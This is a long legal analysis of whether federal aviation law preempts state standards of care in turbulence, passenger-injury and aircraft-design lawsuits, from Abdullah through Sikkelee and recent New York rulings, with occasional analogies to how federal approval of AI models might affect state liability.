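| The lit seatbelt sign | Helps American | Shows that American obeyed the sign rule | Shows that American obeyed the sign rule, but does not settle whether the crew was careless |
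| The crew's silence | Evidence of negligence | Irrelevant unless a rule required an announcement | Evidence of carelessness |
| A passenger with no belt on | The jury decides whether this was reasonable | The passenger broke a federal rule | The passenger broke a federal rule |
| Likely result | Passengers win, as in 1995 | American probably wins | Passengers probably win |

The passengers' best evidence is that the first officer walked to the back of the plane, which shows that the crew expected rough air and had time to make an announcement. Under the reasonable-care standard, an expert could say that a careful crew would have used those ten minutes to warn the cabin. Under 91.13(a), the expert could give much the same testimony but would have to explain why failing to warn passengers made the operation of the aircraft careless.

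In a new trial, a jury could reduce the damages of the passengers who had not fastened their seatbelts. The 1995 jury found that none of the passengers was at fault. But the Third Circuit held that the federal seatbelt rule also sets the standard for the passengers' own negligence, and these passengers had ignored a lit sign.

An airline would find it hard to defend ten minutes of silence under Oklahoma's "utmost care" standard, but a jury applying 91.13(a) might accept that lighting the seatbelt sign was enough.

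A later case in the Third Circuit shows how much proof a court may require. In *Rivlin v. Biomet* (2021), turbulence threw a passenger into the ceiling of an aircraft while the seatbelt sign was off. According to a lawyers' note on Mondaq, the judge required him to identify a federal rule and produce evidence that the operator had violated it. He identified two specific rules and the general rule, 91.13(a). For the specific rules, his expert testified that the pilot had not reviewed charts of the upper winds and had not told passengers to stay belted whenever possible. For the general rule, it was enough that the pilot had turned off the sign and given no warning despite a forecast of turbulence. The judge denied the operator's request to end the case before trial. The passenger had to do more work at the start, but under the general rule he did not have to show much more than he would have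 in an ordinary negligence claim.

### Is this ordinary negligence under a federal name?

The Third Circuit may have replaced state negligence law with a federal standard that is much the same, since being negligent roughly means being careless. The court allowed evidence about a "reasonable standard of care" as long as that standard was compatible with avoiding careless or reckless operation. It was also willing to reinstate a verdict that the jury had reached under territorial law.

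The federal rule forbids careless *or* reckless operation, so a passenger only has to prove carelessness. According to what appears to be FAA guidance, reposted by a user of a pilots' forum in Jetcareers' *Reckless Operation of Aircraft*, neither the statute nor the regulations define "reckless", and the National Transportation Safety Board has treated it as deliberate disregard for the safety of others.

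So the objection is mostly right in a state that requires reasonable care, and the two standards will usually lead to the same verdict. But under the federal standard, a state could not require "utmost care" from airlines, and its legislature could not require a spoken warning before turbulence. Federal procedures may also carry more weight with a court, as they did in *Bradshaw*.

The objection is stronger against the court's reason for preempting state standards, which was to have "one, consistent means of regulating aviation safety". A single federal standard stops states from adopting different ones, but it does not make verdicts uniform, because juries in St. Croix and Philadelphia can disagree about what is careless as easily as about what is reasonable.

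### Two design cases against a federal field

The opposing view comes mainly from two appeals decided in 1993, both about the design of small planes. In *Cleveland*, a pilot was flying a Piper Super Cub from the rear seat to tow a glider for a television commercial. He had replaced the front seat with a camera. The owner of the New Mexico airport, worried about safety, had parked a van on the runway to stop the flight. The plane hit the van during takeoff, and the pilot's head struck the camera. A jury awarded $2.5 million, finding Piper negligent for giving the rear seat a poor forward view and no shoulder harness. An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury had not compared Piper's fault with that of the people responsible for the collision. Piper then added the defense that the Aviation Act preempted the claim.

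The United States supported Piper, arguing that air commerce was "an exclusively federal function", though twenty years earlier it had told the Supreme Court that federal law left room for Burbank's curfew. It relied on a section of the 1958 Act that claimed exclusive national sovereignty over the country's airspace. The Tenth Circuit answered that this section was about keeping out foreign military planes. It ruled against Piper, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in *Piper Aircraft Corp. v. Cleveland* (1993).

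The other case was the Eleventh Circuit's *Public Health Trust of Dade County, Florida v. Lake Aircraft, Inc.* (1993). William Dee was the only passenger in an amphibious plane that crashed into a rock bank while taking off from a lake. The pilot's seat had laced rubber strips to absorb the force of a crash, while Dee's was solid metal, and the pilot suffered lesser injuries. FAA rules permitted energy-absorbing seats but did not require them, and Dee had no adequate evidence that his seat violated any federal standard. The trial judge held that federal law preempted the claim and entered judgment for the manufacturers, but the Eleventh Circuit revived the suit.

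Dee's case tests the disagreement better than the turbulence on Flight 1473 does. If federal design rules were the only standard, he had already lost, and 91.13(a) would not help him because it governs the operation of aircraft, not their design. Under state law, a jury could decide that the manufacturers should have given the passenger the same protection as the pilot. A person injured by an approved AI model would often be in Dee's position, unable to show that anyone broke a federal rule.

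### Minimum standards

The Aviation Act directs the FAA to prescribe "minimum standards", and a minimum ordinarily leaves room for stricter requirements. The trial judge in *Cleveland* read the phrase as allowing states to add stricter standards. The United States suggested instead that it left manufacturers free to make their planes safer than the FAA required. The Tenth Circuit doubted that Congress had worried about manufacturers feeling unable to do that, but it did not have to choose between the readings, because an ambiguous phrase is not "clear and manifest" evidence of an intent to preempt.

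The first of the Third Circuit's two replies in *Abdullah* was that 91.13(a) covers whatever lies beyond the specific minimum rules, so state law has nothing to add. This works reasonably well for pilots and crews but not for design, and in 2016 the Third Circuit itself let design claims proceed under a state standard of care, as AINonline's *Federal Preemption Narrowed for Aviation Product Manufacturers in Sikkelee v Precision Decision* (2016) reported.

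The court also replied that a stricter state standard is displaced whether or not it conflicts with federal law, because field preemption displaces even state rules that are consistent with federal ones. That is true once a court has found that Congress intended federal law to occupy the field. But Congress's intent was the question in this case, and the phrase "minimum standards" is some evidence that Congress did not intend to occupy the field.

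Piper also argued that the FAA had approved the Super Cub's design. The Tenth Circuit was not persuaded, because manufacturers do most of the inspection and testing themselves. The FAA appoints some of their employees to act on its behalf and then makes a "spot check" of the results. The court concluded that certification is "a minimum check on safety". If an AI agency relied heavily on developers' own tests, courts could reason the same way about its approvals. Outside testers of the kind Amodei proposed would make that reasoning harder to apply.

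The court also found no conflict with any federal rule. The FAA required a view "sufficiently extensive, clear, and undistorted" for safe operation, and Piper could have improved the view by raising the rear seat. No rule prevented it from fitting a shoulder harness. Piper compared itself to car manufacturers that had defeated lawsuits over missing air bags. Federal rules had given those manufacturers a choice between several kinds of protection, and a jury that held them liable for leaving out air bags would have taken that choice away. The FAA had not given Piper a comparable set of options for the rear seat. It had just not required a harness on planes of that age, and the court refused to treat every safety measure an agency leaves to the manufacturer as a protected choice.

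### The savings clause and required insurance

The savings clause in the 1958 Act provided that nothing in the statute would "abridge or alter the remedies now existing at common law or by statute". By the late 1950s, many states let injured people sue over defective designs, and courts had applied such law to plane crashes. From this history, the Tenth Circuit concluded that Congress meant to let this state law operate alongside the federal rules.

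The Third Circuit was interpreting the shorter, modern version of the clause, which preserves "any other remedies provided by law" but omits the words "abridge or alter". Congress revised the clause in 1994 when it reorganized the transportation statutes, a reorganization it declared to be "without substantive change", as the Florida District Court of Appeal noted in *Vreeland v. Ferrer* (2010). The new wording should therefore have the same meaning as the old.

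In *Abdullah*, the court held that the clause preserves the right to recover damages but not the state's standard of care. This reading gives the clause some effect while keeping a general clause about remedies from undoing detailed federal regulation. Still, the original wording fits *Cleveland* better. If a state used to require "utmost care" and an injured person must now prove carelessness, that person can still sue, but it is hard to say that federal law has not altered the remedy. An AI statute could avoid this dispute by stating whether it preserves state standards of care as well as the right to sue.

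The requirement that airlines carry liability insurance is less useful to opponents of preemption. Some courts had reasoned that Congress would not require insurance against injury claims if it had preempted state law. The Third Circuit agreed that Congress expected injured people to receive damages, but pointed out that the insurance would pay those damages whether a jury used a federal or a state standard. This reply is convincing because the requirement shows that injury suits survive but has little bearing on the standard of care.

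### The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978

The 1978 clause preempts state law only on airline prices, routes and services. Both courts in the 1993 cases inferred that Congress probably did not mean to preempt safety law, because it left safety off that list. Lawyers call this principle *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, meaning that to express one thing is to exclude another.

The Supreme Court had strengthened the principle in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a case about cigarette warnings. In *Lake Aircraft*, the Eleventh Circuit based nearly its whole decision on it. The Tenth Circuit added that Congress had considered safety in 1978. Congress had asked for annual reports on air safety and for new safety rules where needed, yet it preempted only state laws on the commercial side of aviation.

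In *Abdullah*, the Third Circuit recommended taking the Latin maxim with "a grain of common sense". Congress passed the 1978 law to stop states from replacing federal economic regulation with their own. Airlines compete on price, routes and service, but they must all meet safety standards, so a law about competition had no reason to address safety. The 1978 law also could not settle what Congress had meant in 1958.

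The Third Circuit had the stronger argument, although the 1978 clause still has some value as evidence. In *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995), the Supreme Court had explained that *Cipollone* described a reasonable inference, not a fixed rule. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), it held that an express clause does not rule out conflict preemption. *The Future of Federal Preemption in Aviation*, by Kreindler, a law firm that represents crash victims, lists *Geier* among the rulings likely to influence the Court if it takes an aviation case. An express clause is stronger evidence against field preemption than against conflict preemption. As Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Cipollone*, such a clause tends to contradict the idea that Congress meant to occupy a field broader than the clause describes.

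This matters for AI bills that would preempt state law on a few named subjects. A state could argue from *Lake Aircraft* that Congress left state law on all other subjects in place. A developer could reply from *Abdullah* that a clause about one subject reveals little about what Congress intended for another. That reply would be weaker if Congress wrote the clause and created the agency in the same statute, rather than twenty years apart as in aviation.

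### Traditional state power

States have long regulated safety and provided compensation for injuries. In *Cleveland*, the Tenth Circuit therefore began with the presumption against preemption and found no clear evidence that Congress meant to displace state injury law.

The Third Circuit also quoted the presumption near the start of *Abdullah*. But it later said it did not have to consider whether aviation safety was a traditional state subject, because it had already found that federal law occupied the field. This reasoning is circular because, under *Rice*, the presumption is a reason to hesitate before finding a field preempted, so a court has to apply it first.

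The long history of federal flight regulation, which began in 1926, would have been a better answer to the presumption against preemption. In *Locke*, a year after *Abdullah*, the Supreme Court set the presumption aside because of a similarly long federal history. That reasoning would support federal control over how crews fly. It is less persuasive for lawsuits, because states governed compensation for injuries long before there were airlines.

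### The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994

Makers of small planes blamed part of their decline on lawsuits. Piper built 5,200 aircraft in 1978 and was in bankruptcy by 1991. Congress responded in 1994 with the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats. The act bars most accident suits against the manufacturer of a plane or part that is more than 18 years old. A manufacturer loses this protection if it knowingly misled the FAA about the safety of the design.

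Congress would have had little reason to pass the law if FAA approval already defeated design claims. It evidently believed that manufacturers faced liability under state law, and it chose to put a time limit on that liability rather than end it. The pilot in *Cleveland* could still have sued under the new law, because Piper sold his plane in 1970 and it crashed in 1983, within the time limit.

The Third Circuit did not mention the 1994 Act in *Abdullah*. Kreindler says few courts have considered the Act. It won a ruling from one that did, in *Monroe v. Cessna*, where the judge found the reasoning in *Cleveland* and *Lake Aircraft* "more sound" and refused to hold the claims preempted.

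This argument has limits. The 1994 Act is about manufacturers, so it has little bearing on how a crew should handle turbulence. A time limit would also make sense if state suits used federal standards, since manufacturers would want protection from those suits too. And the objection that a later Congress cannot explain an earlier one applies even more to the 1994 Act than to the 1978 law. Still, the 1994 Act and the savings clause together make it difficult to argue that Congress wanted the FAA's approval of a design to be conclusive.

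### Damages under a federal standard

The Third Circuit held that federal law sets the standard of care but that passengers could still sue for damages under state law. It had to explain why these suits were allowed, because damages awards pressure companies to change their behavior and so regulate safety to some extent. If states may not regulate air safety, it might seem that they may not award damages for unsafe flying either.

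The Third Circuit relied on *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), in which the Supreme Court let a jury award damages for injury from plutonium contamination even though states could not regulate nuclear safety. The Supreme Court accepted that this created some tension, but thought Congress had been willing to "tolerate" it. The Third Circuit concluded that Congress had been equally willing when it passed the Aviation Act. Congress had preserved other remedies and required airlines to insure against injury claims. It had not created a federal right to damages for people injured in the operation of aircraft, so without state law they would have had no remedy.

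In *Abdullah*, the Third Circuit divided an airline passenger's claim the same way it had divided earlier lawsuits over the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In those lawsuits, it had held that federal law set the standard of care, but that whether federal law also controlled causation and damages was a separate question.

*Silkwood* supports the state damages in this arrangement but not the federal standard of care. Under the passage the Third Circuit quoted, a claim for damages should fail only if federal and state standards are in "irreconcilable conflict", or if applying a state standard would frustrate the purpose of the federal law. That test assumes a jury may use a state standard. The Third Circuit applied it and found that a territorial standard in a damages action would not frustrate the objectives of federal law. If so, it is unclear why the Virgin Islands jury could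 not use one. In *Cleveland*, the Tenth Circuit had cited *Silkwood* for the broader point that Congress can reserve safety regulation for the federal government and still leave injury law on the same subject to the states.

The Southern District of Florida applied this division in a later turbulence case, *In Re American Airlines, Flight 869* (2001). Several passengers had sued after another American flight hit rough air between Miami and San Juan in January 1996. One of them, Jane Felix, was a Virgin Islands resident on a domestic trip. The judge used the federal standard from *Abdullah* to decide whether the airline was liable to her and Virgin Islands law to decide her compensatory damages. A treaty governed the claims of passengers on international trips.

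The judge applied *Abdullah* to Felix's claim because she had filed it in the Virgin Islands, where the Third Circuit's decisions are binding, and because both sides agreed. The court in *Abdullah* had wanted a single national standard, but whether that standard governed a passenger's case could still depend on where she sued.

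## Where the courts disagree: flight, cabin service and aircraft design

*Abdullah* concerned a crew's conduct during a flight, while the two 1993 decisions on the other side concerned the design of small planes. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore exist only because the courts were deciding different kinds of cases. Comparing suits on the same subject is the best way to tell. Design matters most here because an FAA type certificate is the closest thing in aviation to federal approval of an AI model.

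### Warnings and flying

In *Witty v. Delta Air Lines* (2004), a passenger who developed a blood clot said Delta should have warned him of the risk. The Fifth Circuit held that federal law preempts state rules on safety warnings to passengers. The Third Circuit later noted in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corporation* (2016) that the Fifth Circuit had not found a wider field preempted. In other suits, such as *McLennan v. American Eurocopter* (2001), the Fifth Circuit has applied state law to product liability claims about aircraft.

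The Ninth Circuit went further in *Montalvo v. Spirit Airlines* (2007), which involved similar claims about the medical risks of long flights. It agreed with *Abdullah* that federal law occupies the whole field of aviation safety, and it held that this field includes passenger warnings because the FAA regulates them pervasively. Under this approach, a passenger who sues over the lack of a warning that no federal rule requires will usually lose. In *Ventress v. Japan Airlines* (2014), the same court held that federal law also preempts state claims involving pilots' qualifications and medical fitness.

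The Sixth Circuit's *Greene v. B.F. Goodrich Avionics Systems* (2005), a case about a navigational instrument, is harder to classify. According to the law firm Day Pitney (2019), the court held that federal law preempts claims that a manufacturer failed to warn about its product. Yet in the same opinion the court also analyzed the instrument's design at length under Kentucky law. The Third Circuit concluded that *Greene* must leave design claims to the states, since the Kentucky analysis would otherwise have been pointless. It is odd to apply federal law to the warnings about an instrument and state law to its design, but one possible explanation is that FAA rules already require manufacturers to report defects to the agency.

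Two other circuits have been friendlier to state law. In *Bennett v. Southwest Airlines* (2007), the Seventh Circuit wrote that Illinois tort law supplied the claim, but this is weak evidence about preemption because all the parties agreed on that point and the defendants had dropped their argument that federal law occupies the field. Courts in the Eleventh Circuit still follow *Lake Aircraft*, which rejected a general field of aviation safety. A passenger hurt by turbulence could presumably rely on a state's standard of care in the Eleventh Circuit, but not in the Third, nor in the Tenth after *Bradshaw*. The circuits do disagree, although *Lake Aircraft* was a design case and its inference from the 1978 airline clause is now weaker.

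### Stairs, wheelchairs and leaving the plane

In *Martin v. Midwest Express Holdings* (2009), a passenger sued after falling from an aircraft's stairs, and the Ninth Circuit had to decide how far *Montalvo* reached. Because the FAA did not regulate aircraft stairs pervasively, Judge Alex Kozinski left the claim that the stairs were defective to state law, even though the court still regarded aviation safety as a preempted field.

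The Third Circuit narrowed *Abdullah* a year later. Joseph Elassaad, who had lost a leg and walked with crutches, flew from Boston to Philadelphia in February 2004 on a small jet whose door had built-in steps with a railing on only one side. On his way out, he fell off the open side and injured his shoulder. He had not asked for help because he thought the crew could only offer to carry him, which he considered demeaning. He said he would have accepted an electronic lift if he had known about it, and the flight attendant admitted not mentioning one.

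In *Elassaad v. Independence Air, Inc.* (2010), the airline argued that federal disability rules required it to help only passengers who asked, and the trial judge agreed. Judge Marjorie Rendell reversed for the Third Circuit. She explained that *Abdullah* had dealt with safety in the air, since the rules it discussed were about pilots and flight. States had traditionally handled claims about falls, and nothing in the Aviation Act clearly displaced their law once the plane had stopped at its destination. The disability rules did not set the standard of care for safety either. The ruling considerably narrowed the broad field of federal preemption described in *Abdullah*.

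The Ninth Circuit set out its two-step test in *Gilstrap v. United Air Lines* (2013), in which a passenger who had trouble walking sued United, alleging that it had not given her the help she needed at airports. A court first asks whether pervasive federal regulations govern the area of aviation at issue. If they do, federal law supplies the standard of care; otherwise the state's standard applies. The court then asks separately whether the plaintiff can still seek a remedy under state law. The Ninth Circuit held that the federal disability rules set the standard for when an airline must assist a passenger, but that she could still seek damages under state law if United had broken those rules.

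Elassaad would probably have lost under *Gilstrap*, because the disability rules required help on request and he did not ask for any. The two courts agree about defective stairs but disagree about assistance for disabled passengers.

The March 2026 JetBlue ruling followed *Elassaad*. According to the View from the Wing travel blog post *Where Does Federal Law End On An Airline Trip*, Vivian Rose fell when her bag caught on something as she was getting off a flight from Boston to Chicago in May 2024. JetBlue wanted the judge to apply the federal "careless or reckless" rule, while Rose relied on Illinois law, including its "highest degree of care" standard. JetBlue cited federal rules on where flight attendants must be while passengers leave, an argument that would be stronger under the Ninth Circuit's test. Rose still has to prove that JetBlue did something wrong, and the magistrate judge's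 decision does not bind other courts.

### The Sikkelee crash

In July 2005, David Sikkelee's rented Cessna 172 crashed shortly after he took off from a small airport in Brevard, North Carolina, and he died of his injuries and burns. His widow, Jill Sikkelee, blamed the carburetor, which mixes fuel and air for the engine. Four bolts held its two halves together, and metal tabs were supposed to keep the bolts from turning. She said vibration loosened the bolts and let raw fuel leak into the engine.

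Lycoming, a division of Avco, had built the engine in 1969 under an FAA type certificate that covered the carburetor. Sikkelee sued Lycoming and 16 other defendants in 2007 under state law. In 2010 a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed her original claims, reading *Abdullah* to mean that federal law set the standard of care for all of air safety. Sikkelee then rewrote her complaint to allege violations of at least 14 federal regulations.

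That created a problem when the judge tried to write instructions for the jury. The most relevant regulation required a fuel system to supply "an appropriate mixture of fuel" in all flight conditions. A jury could learn from it that the engine should not have failed, but not how careful Lycoming should have been in designing the engine. A new judge, Matthew Brann, said the plaintiff's proposed instructions were "all but completely unable to assist the Court". He then decided that the type certificate itself must be the federal standard, which meant that Lycoming had satisfied the standard on the day it received the certificate. The only claim he let continue was that Lycoming had failed to report defects to the FAA. Brann admitted that the result seemed to have "little to do with Congressional intent" and invited an immediate appeal.

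### No federal field for aircraft design

The Third Circuit reversed in April 2016. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that *Abdullah* covered operations in the air, and that Congress had shown no clear intent to preempt product liability claims, which are suits over defective products. She gave three reasons why the FAA's design rules differ from its flight rules.

Flight rules govern how people operate aircraft, while design rules set out what an applicant must show to receive a certificate and are not meant to govern design in general. Design rules also vary in how specific they are. One requires an electric ignition system to have at least two igniters, while another requires only that a lubrication system "must function properly". Finally, the FAA has no rule for designers like section 91.13(a), the ban on careless or reckless flying that supplied a federal standard in *Abdullah*, and neither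 the company nor the FAA could identify an equivalent.

The lack of a general rule is the most persuasive of these reasons, because it had made the trial unworkable. But it is also the easiest for an agency to change. If the FAA adopted a rule against careless design, a manufacturer could argue that federal law now supplied a standard in both areas. Krause's other arguments would still apply, most importantly that Congress had not clearly asked for such a standard.

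She also relied on history. Congress created type certificates in 1938 and copied those provisions word for word into the 1958 Act. Between those dates, injured people sued aircraft makers under ordinary negligence law. In *Prashker v. Beech Aircraft* (1958), decided a month before Congress passed the Act, the Third Circuit itself considered whether a plane that broke up in midair was negligently designed, and it treated the plane's federal certification as one part of the evidence. If certificates did not preempt such suits before 1958, the same words should not have begun to do so afterward. Perhaps no one raised preemption in those early suits. Even so, Lycoming lacked the evidence it needed that Congress meant to change the practice.

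Krause thought the 1994 time limit on suits against makers of small planes confirmed her reading. Lycoming answered that the limit would still apply to some suits under its own reading, because people could always sue a manufacturer that hid defects from the FAA. But Congress exempted those suits from the limit.

### Comparisons with other federal approvals

Lycoming's best precedent was *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that federal law barred state design claims over a medical device that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's most rigorous review. The Third Circuit agreed that this review resembles type certification, since both involve extensive documentation and stop the maker from changing an approved design without permission. But *Riegel* depended on an express preemption clause for medical devices, and Congress wrote no such clause for aircraft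 design. A developer of federally approved AI models would face the same obstacle if Congress did not write one for AI.

The company also cited oil tankers and locomotives, where the Supreme Court has found field preemption. Krause replied that the tanker cases struck down state regulations and did not bar injury claims. The locomotive cases do bar such claims, but they follow a 1926 decision about a different statute.

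She thought boats were a better comparison. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a family claimed that an outboard motor should have had a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided not to. The Supreme Court let the suit continue, because a decision not to require a safety feature does not establish a federal policy against it. Like the Aviation Act, the federal boating law has a savings clause and provides for minimum standards.

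Krause found no other court that had treated a certificate as conclusive proof of due care. Brann had reasoned that the certificate had to serve as the standard of care because no federal standard existed. The Third Circuit concluded instead that state law still supplied the standard.

### The government's position

The Third Circuit had asked for the views of the FAA, which was represented by a Justice Department lawyer and took a position between the two sides. The FAA said federal law occupies the field of design safety, so juries should use federal standards of care. But it did not think a type certificate defeats every claim about a certified product. In a passage quoted in the Third Circuit's opinion, the FAA conceded that design suits are in "some tension" with national uniformity, and said Congress had balanced uniformity against letting states compensate accident victims.

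For individual claims, the FAA proposed a test based on what it had actually decided. If the FAA expressly approved a design feature in the certificate or the documents it incorporates, a state suit demanding a different feature is preempted, because the manufacturer must build what the FAA approved. A suit can continue if the FAA left the feature to the manufacturer, if the part departs from the approved design, or if the claim concerns advice the manufacturer gave after certification.

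The court rejected the argument about federal standards, partly because the FAA could not say what the standard was, but it found the argument about certificates persuasive. A court weighs an agency's opinion on preemption by how thorough, consistent and convincing it is, rather than deferring to it automatically. The FAA was well placed to explain how certification works, but no better placed than a judge to say what Congress intended in 1958.

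### What conflict preemption still blocks

Although federal law does not occupy the field of aircraft design, it can preempt a particular state-law claim. A manufacturer may not make a major change to a certified design without the FAA's approval. Minor changes are easier, and some manufacturers can make them without seeking approval for each one. If a jury verdict would require a major change, the manufacturer may be unable to comply with both state law and its certificate.

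The Third Circuit took its test from drug cases. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed a claim over a brand-name drug's warning label because the company could have strengthened the label without first getting permission. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), it barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs, who must copy the brand-name label exactly. Under this test, a claim survives only if the company could "independently do under federal law what state law requires of it". The Third Circuit added that the mere possibility of the FAA approving a better design does not save a claim.

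Jill Sikkelee argued that certificates deserve no weight even here, because the FAA delegates about 90 percent of its certification work to private people and organizations, some of them the manufacturers themselves. The court shared some of her concern but rejected the argument, because the FAA still makes the final decision and the Supreme Court had enforced federal drug approvals despite similar complaints about the regulator. Weak federal review is therefore a reason not to infer that federal law preempts the whole field, but a company must still obey an approval it has received.

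### The 2018 appeal

The Supreme Court declined to hear Avco's challenge to the 2016 ruling, and the case went back to Judge Brann. In 2017 he ruled for Lycoming again, this time because it could not have changed the carburetor on its own. The Third Circuit reversed him a second time in October 2018, holding that Lycoming had not produced "clear evidence" that the FAA would have refused a change. The opinion is included in Avco's *Appendix* (2019) to its next Supreme Court petition.

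The engine's history made that difficult. The FAA had originally required safety wire to keep the carburetor's bolts from loosening. Lycoming asked to use the metal tabs instead, and the FAA agreed. Lycoming made the change through an order signed by its own FAA-designated engineer. By 1972 the FAA had sent the company 45 reports about the problem and asked what it proposed to do. In a memorandum that year, the FAA said the holder of a type certificate is responsible for correcting problems in service. Lycoming told mechanics to check and tighten the screws. In 2004 the company that had taken over the carburetor line warned Lycoming of a "trend" of loose screws on this model, especially in Cessna 172s, and suggested considering another way of attaching the halves.

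The two Third Circuit rulings are hard to reconcile. In 2016 the court said that possible FAA approval would not save a claim from preemption, but in 2018 it required Lycoming to show that the FAA would have refused approval. The facts may explain the difference. Lycoming held the certificate, had already changed this part, and had one of its engineers sign the order, so it was more like a brand-name drug company than a generic one. A manufacturer that had asked the FAA to approve a safer design and been refused would have a much better defense.

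The law firm Jones Day (2018) called the decision "narrow" and "fact-based" and advised defendants to keep raising conflict preemption. It thought the dissenting judge had the stronger argument. The court still rejected Sikkelee's claim that Lycoming had failed to notify the FAA, and it left a jury to decide whether the carburetor had caused the crash.

Avco asked the Supreme Court to review the second ruling, and the Court refused in 2020. Neither refusal endorses the Third Circuit's reasoning or binds any other court.

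The Washington Supreme Court had meanwhile reached a similar result in *Estate of Becker v. Avco* (2017), holding that the Aviation Act does not preempt a state product liability claim over an aircraft engine's fuel system. This support matters because state courts hear many crash suits and do not have to follow federal appeals courts on questions of federal law.

### The Second Circuit and New York

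Decisions from the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, look more favorable to manufacturers. In *Fawemimo v. American Airlines* (2018), the court held that the preempted field included the design and installation of FAA-approved seat-back monitors, as Day Pitney explained. But the defendant was an airline, and the court ruled by summary order, which does not bind later panels.

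The question came up again after an Army helicopter crashed during a training exercise at Fort Benning, Georgia, in August 2011, killing both pilots. About 36 seconds before the crash, the electronic module that controls fuel to the engine had detected a fault and stopped adjusting the flow automatically. The pilots' families blamed a defective component in the module and a maintenance manual that did not tell mechanics to check it. The Army's contract had required the engine to have an FAA type certificate. In 2019 a federal judge in Connecticut ruled for the manufacturers, Goodrich and Rolls-Royce, reasoning that state law on aircraft components would interfere with uniform federal standards. No court of appeals had ruled so broadly for a manufacturer.

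In *Jones v. Goodrich Pump & Engine Control Systems, Inc.* (2023), the Second Circuit vacated the judgment and sent the case back. The Aviation Act lets the FAA regulate "civil aircraft", a term that excludes aircraft the armed forces own or operate, so Congress did not include military aircraft in the preempted field. The Army could not extend the field by asking for an FAA certificate in a contract, because preemption depends on what Congress intended. The United States, which supported neither party, had made the same point about the contract.

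The manufacturers could still win under a separate rule that protects military contractors if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor warned of known dangers. The Second Circuit left that defense to the trial judge. If the defense failed, the families had enough evidence to take at least their manufacturing defect claim to a jury.

*Jones* neither rejects nor adopts *Sikkelee*. The Second Circuit described the preempted field as "civilian aircraft safety" without saying whether that includes design. Kreindler's *Aviation Federal Preemption and Products Liability Standards* also concludes that the court has not squarely addressed the issue. Kreindler's lawyers had filed a brief supporting the families, and Day Pitney represented Goodrich, so both firms had reason to look for an answer.

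In March 2026, a New York appeals court held in *Fabia v. Power Authority of the State of New York*, in an opinion by Justice William Ford (2026), that the preempted field includes aircraft design as well as operation. The case arose from a 2018 accident in which a helicopter carrying two repair workers touched a power line and caught fire, and its co-pilot jumped from about 75 feet. He sued the power authority and its contractors for negligence and under state workplace laws, two of which impose strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness). The court let the negligence claim continue under section 91.13(a), along with a related workplace safety claim, but not the strict liability claims.

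*Fabia* openly disagrees with *Scaletta v. Michels Power*, where another New York appeals court had recently let an injured repair worker use the same state laws after a similar accident. The facts differ somewhat, since the worker in *Scaletta* was on a platform outside the helicopter and the plaintiff in *Fabia* was helping to fly it. But the courts also disagreed about the test. The *Scaletta* court asked whether the claims would interfere with air safety, while Ford asked whether they would interfere with federal *regulation* of air safety. Ford thought they would, because a liable contractor would want a say in decisions that federal rules give to the pilot.

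His opinion is weaker on the standard of care. He calls section 91.13(a) a "recklessness standard" that conflicts with ordinary negligence, although the rule also forbids carelessness. His statement about design came in a case in which no manufacturer was a defendant. If New York courts applied that statement to a manufacturer, they would need a federal standard for design, and Brann could not find one in the Pennsylvania case.

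### Which disagreements are real

The table lists the leading accident case on each subject. "Federal" means that federal law displaced the state's standard of care.

| Circuit | Subject | Standard | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Approved seat-back monitors | Federal | *Fawemimo* (2018), not binding |
| Second | Military helicopter engine | State, unless the contractor defense applies | *Jones* (2023) |
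| Third | Turbulence | Federal | *Abdullah* (1999) |
| Third | Leaving a parked plane | State | *Elassaad* (2010) |
| Third | Aircraft design | State, subject to conflict preemption | *Sikkelee* (2016, 2018) |
| Fifth | Warnings to passengers | Federal | *Witty* (2004) |
| Fifth | Aircraft design | State | *McLennan* (2001) |
| Sixth | A manufacturer's warnings | Federal | *Greene* (2005) |
| Sixth | Instrument design | State | *Greene* (2005) |
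| Seventh | Airline accident | State law, by agreement | *Bennett* (2007) |
| Ninth | Medical warnings to passengers | Federal | *Montalvo* (2007) |
| Ninth | Aircraft stairs | State | *Martin* (2009) |
| Ninth | Help for disabled passengers | Federal | *Gilstrap* (2013) |
| Tenth | Emergency descent | Federal | *Bradshaw* (2024) |
| Tenth | Aircraft design | State | *Cleveland* (1993) |
| Eleventh | Aircraft design | State | *Lake Aircraft* (1993) |

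The courts' disagreements mostly follow the subject of the claim. The Third, Ninth and Tenth Circuits all apply federal standards to some claims and state standards to others. In its 2010 decision on New Mexico's liquor rules, the Tenth Circuit held that federal law occupies the field of aviation safety, but it distinguished *Cleveland* without overruling it. The Third Circuit could therefore say in 2016 that no federal appeals court had placed a product liability claim under a federal standard of care. On aircraft design, the conflict so far is between the Third Circuit and judges in New York and Connecticut who would extend the federal field to cover it.

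The circuits also define the field differently. The Third Circuit has limited *Abdullah* to safety in the air. The Ninth looks at how thoroughly the FAA has regulated the particular subject, and the Second asks whether the state rule interferes enough with federal regulation to be preempted. The Third Circuit has said that tests like the last two define the field so narrowly that they resemble conflict preemption. The label "field preemption" therefore matters less than how a court defines the field. A state rule is more likely to survive if the court defines the field by existing federal rules than if it defines the field by the agency's general mission.

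### Uniform design rules or compensation

The best argument for federal control of design is that engineering involves trade-offs that a single lawsuit does not show. A maker of wide-body airliners may submit 300,000 drawings and 2,000 engineering reports for a type certificate and complete 1,600 hours of flight tests. The FAA can consider the whole aircraft, while a jury sees one crash and one failed part and has little reason to ask what new danger a different part might create. Juries in different states could also impose design requirements that no single aircraft could meet. In *Sikkelee*, an industry association raised this concern about inconsistent verdicts.

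This argument is strongest when the FAA examined the disputed feature and chose it, but conflict preemption may already protect the manufacturer then. Field preemption would mainly add protection for features the FAA left to the manufacturer or never studied, where the case for trusting the agency's judgment is weakest.

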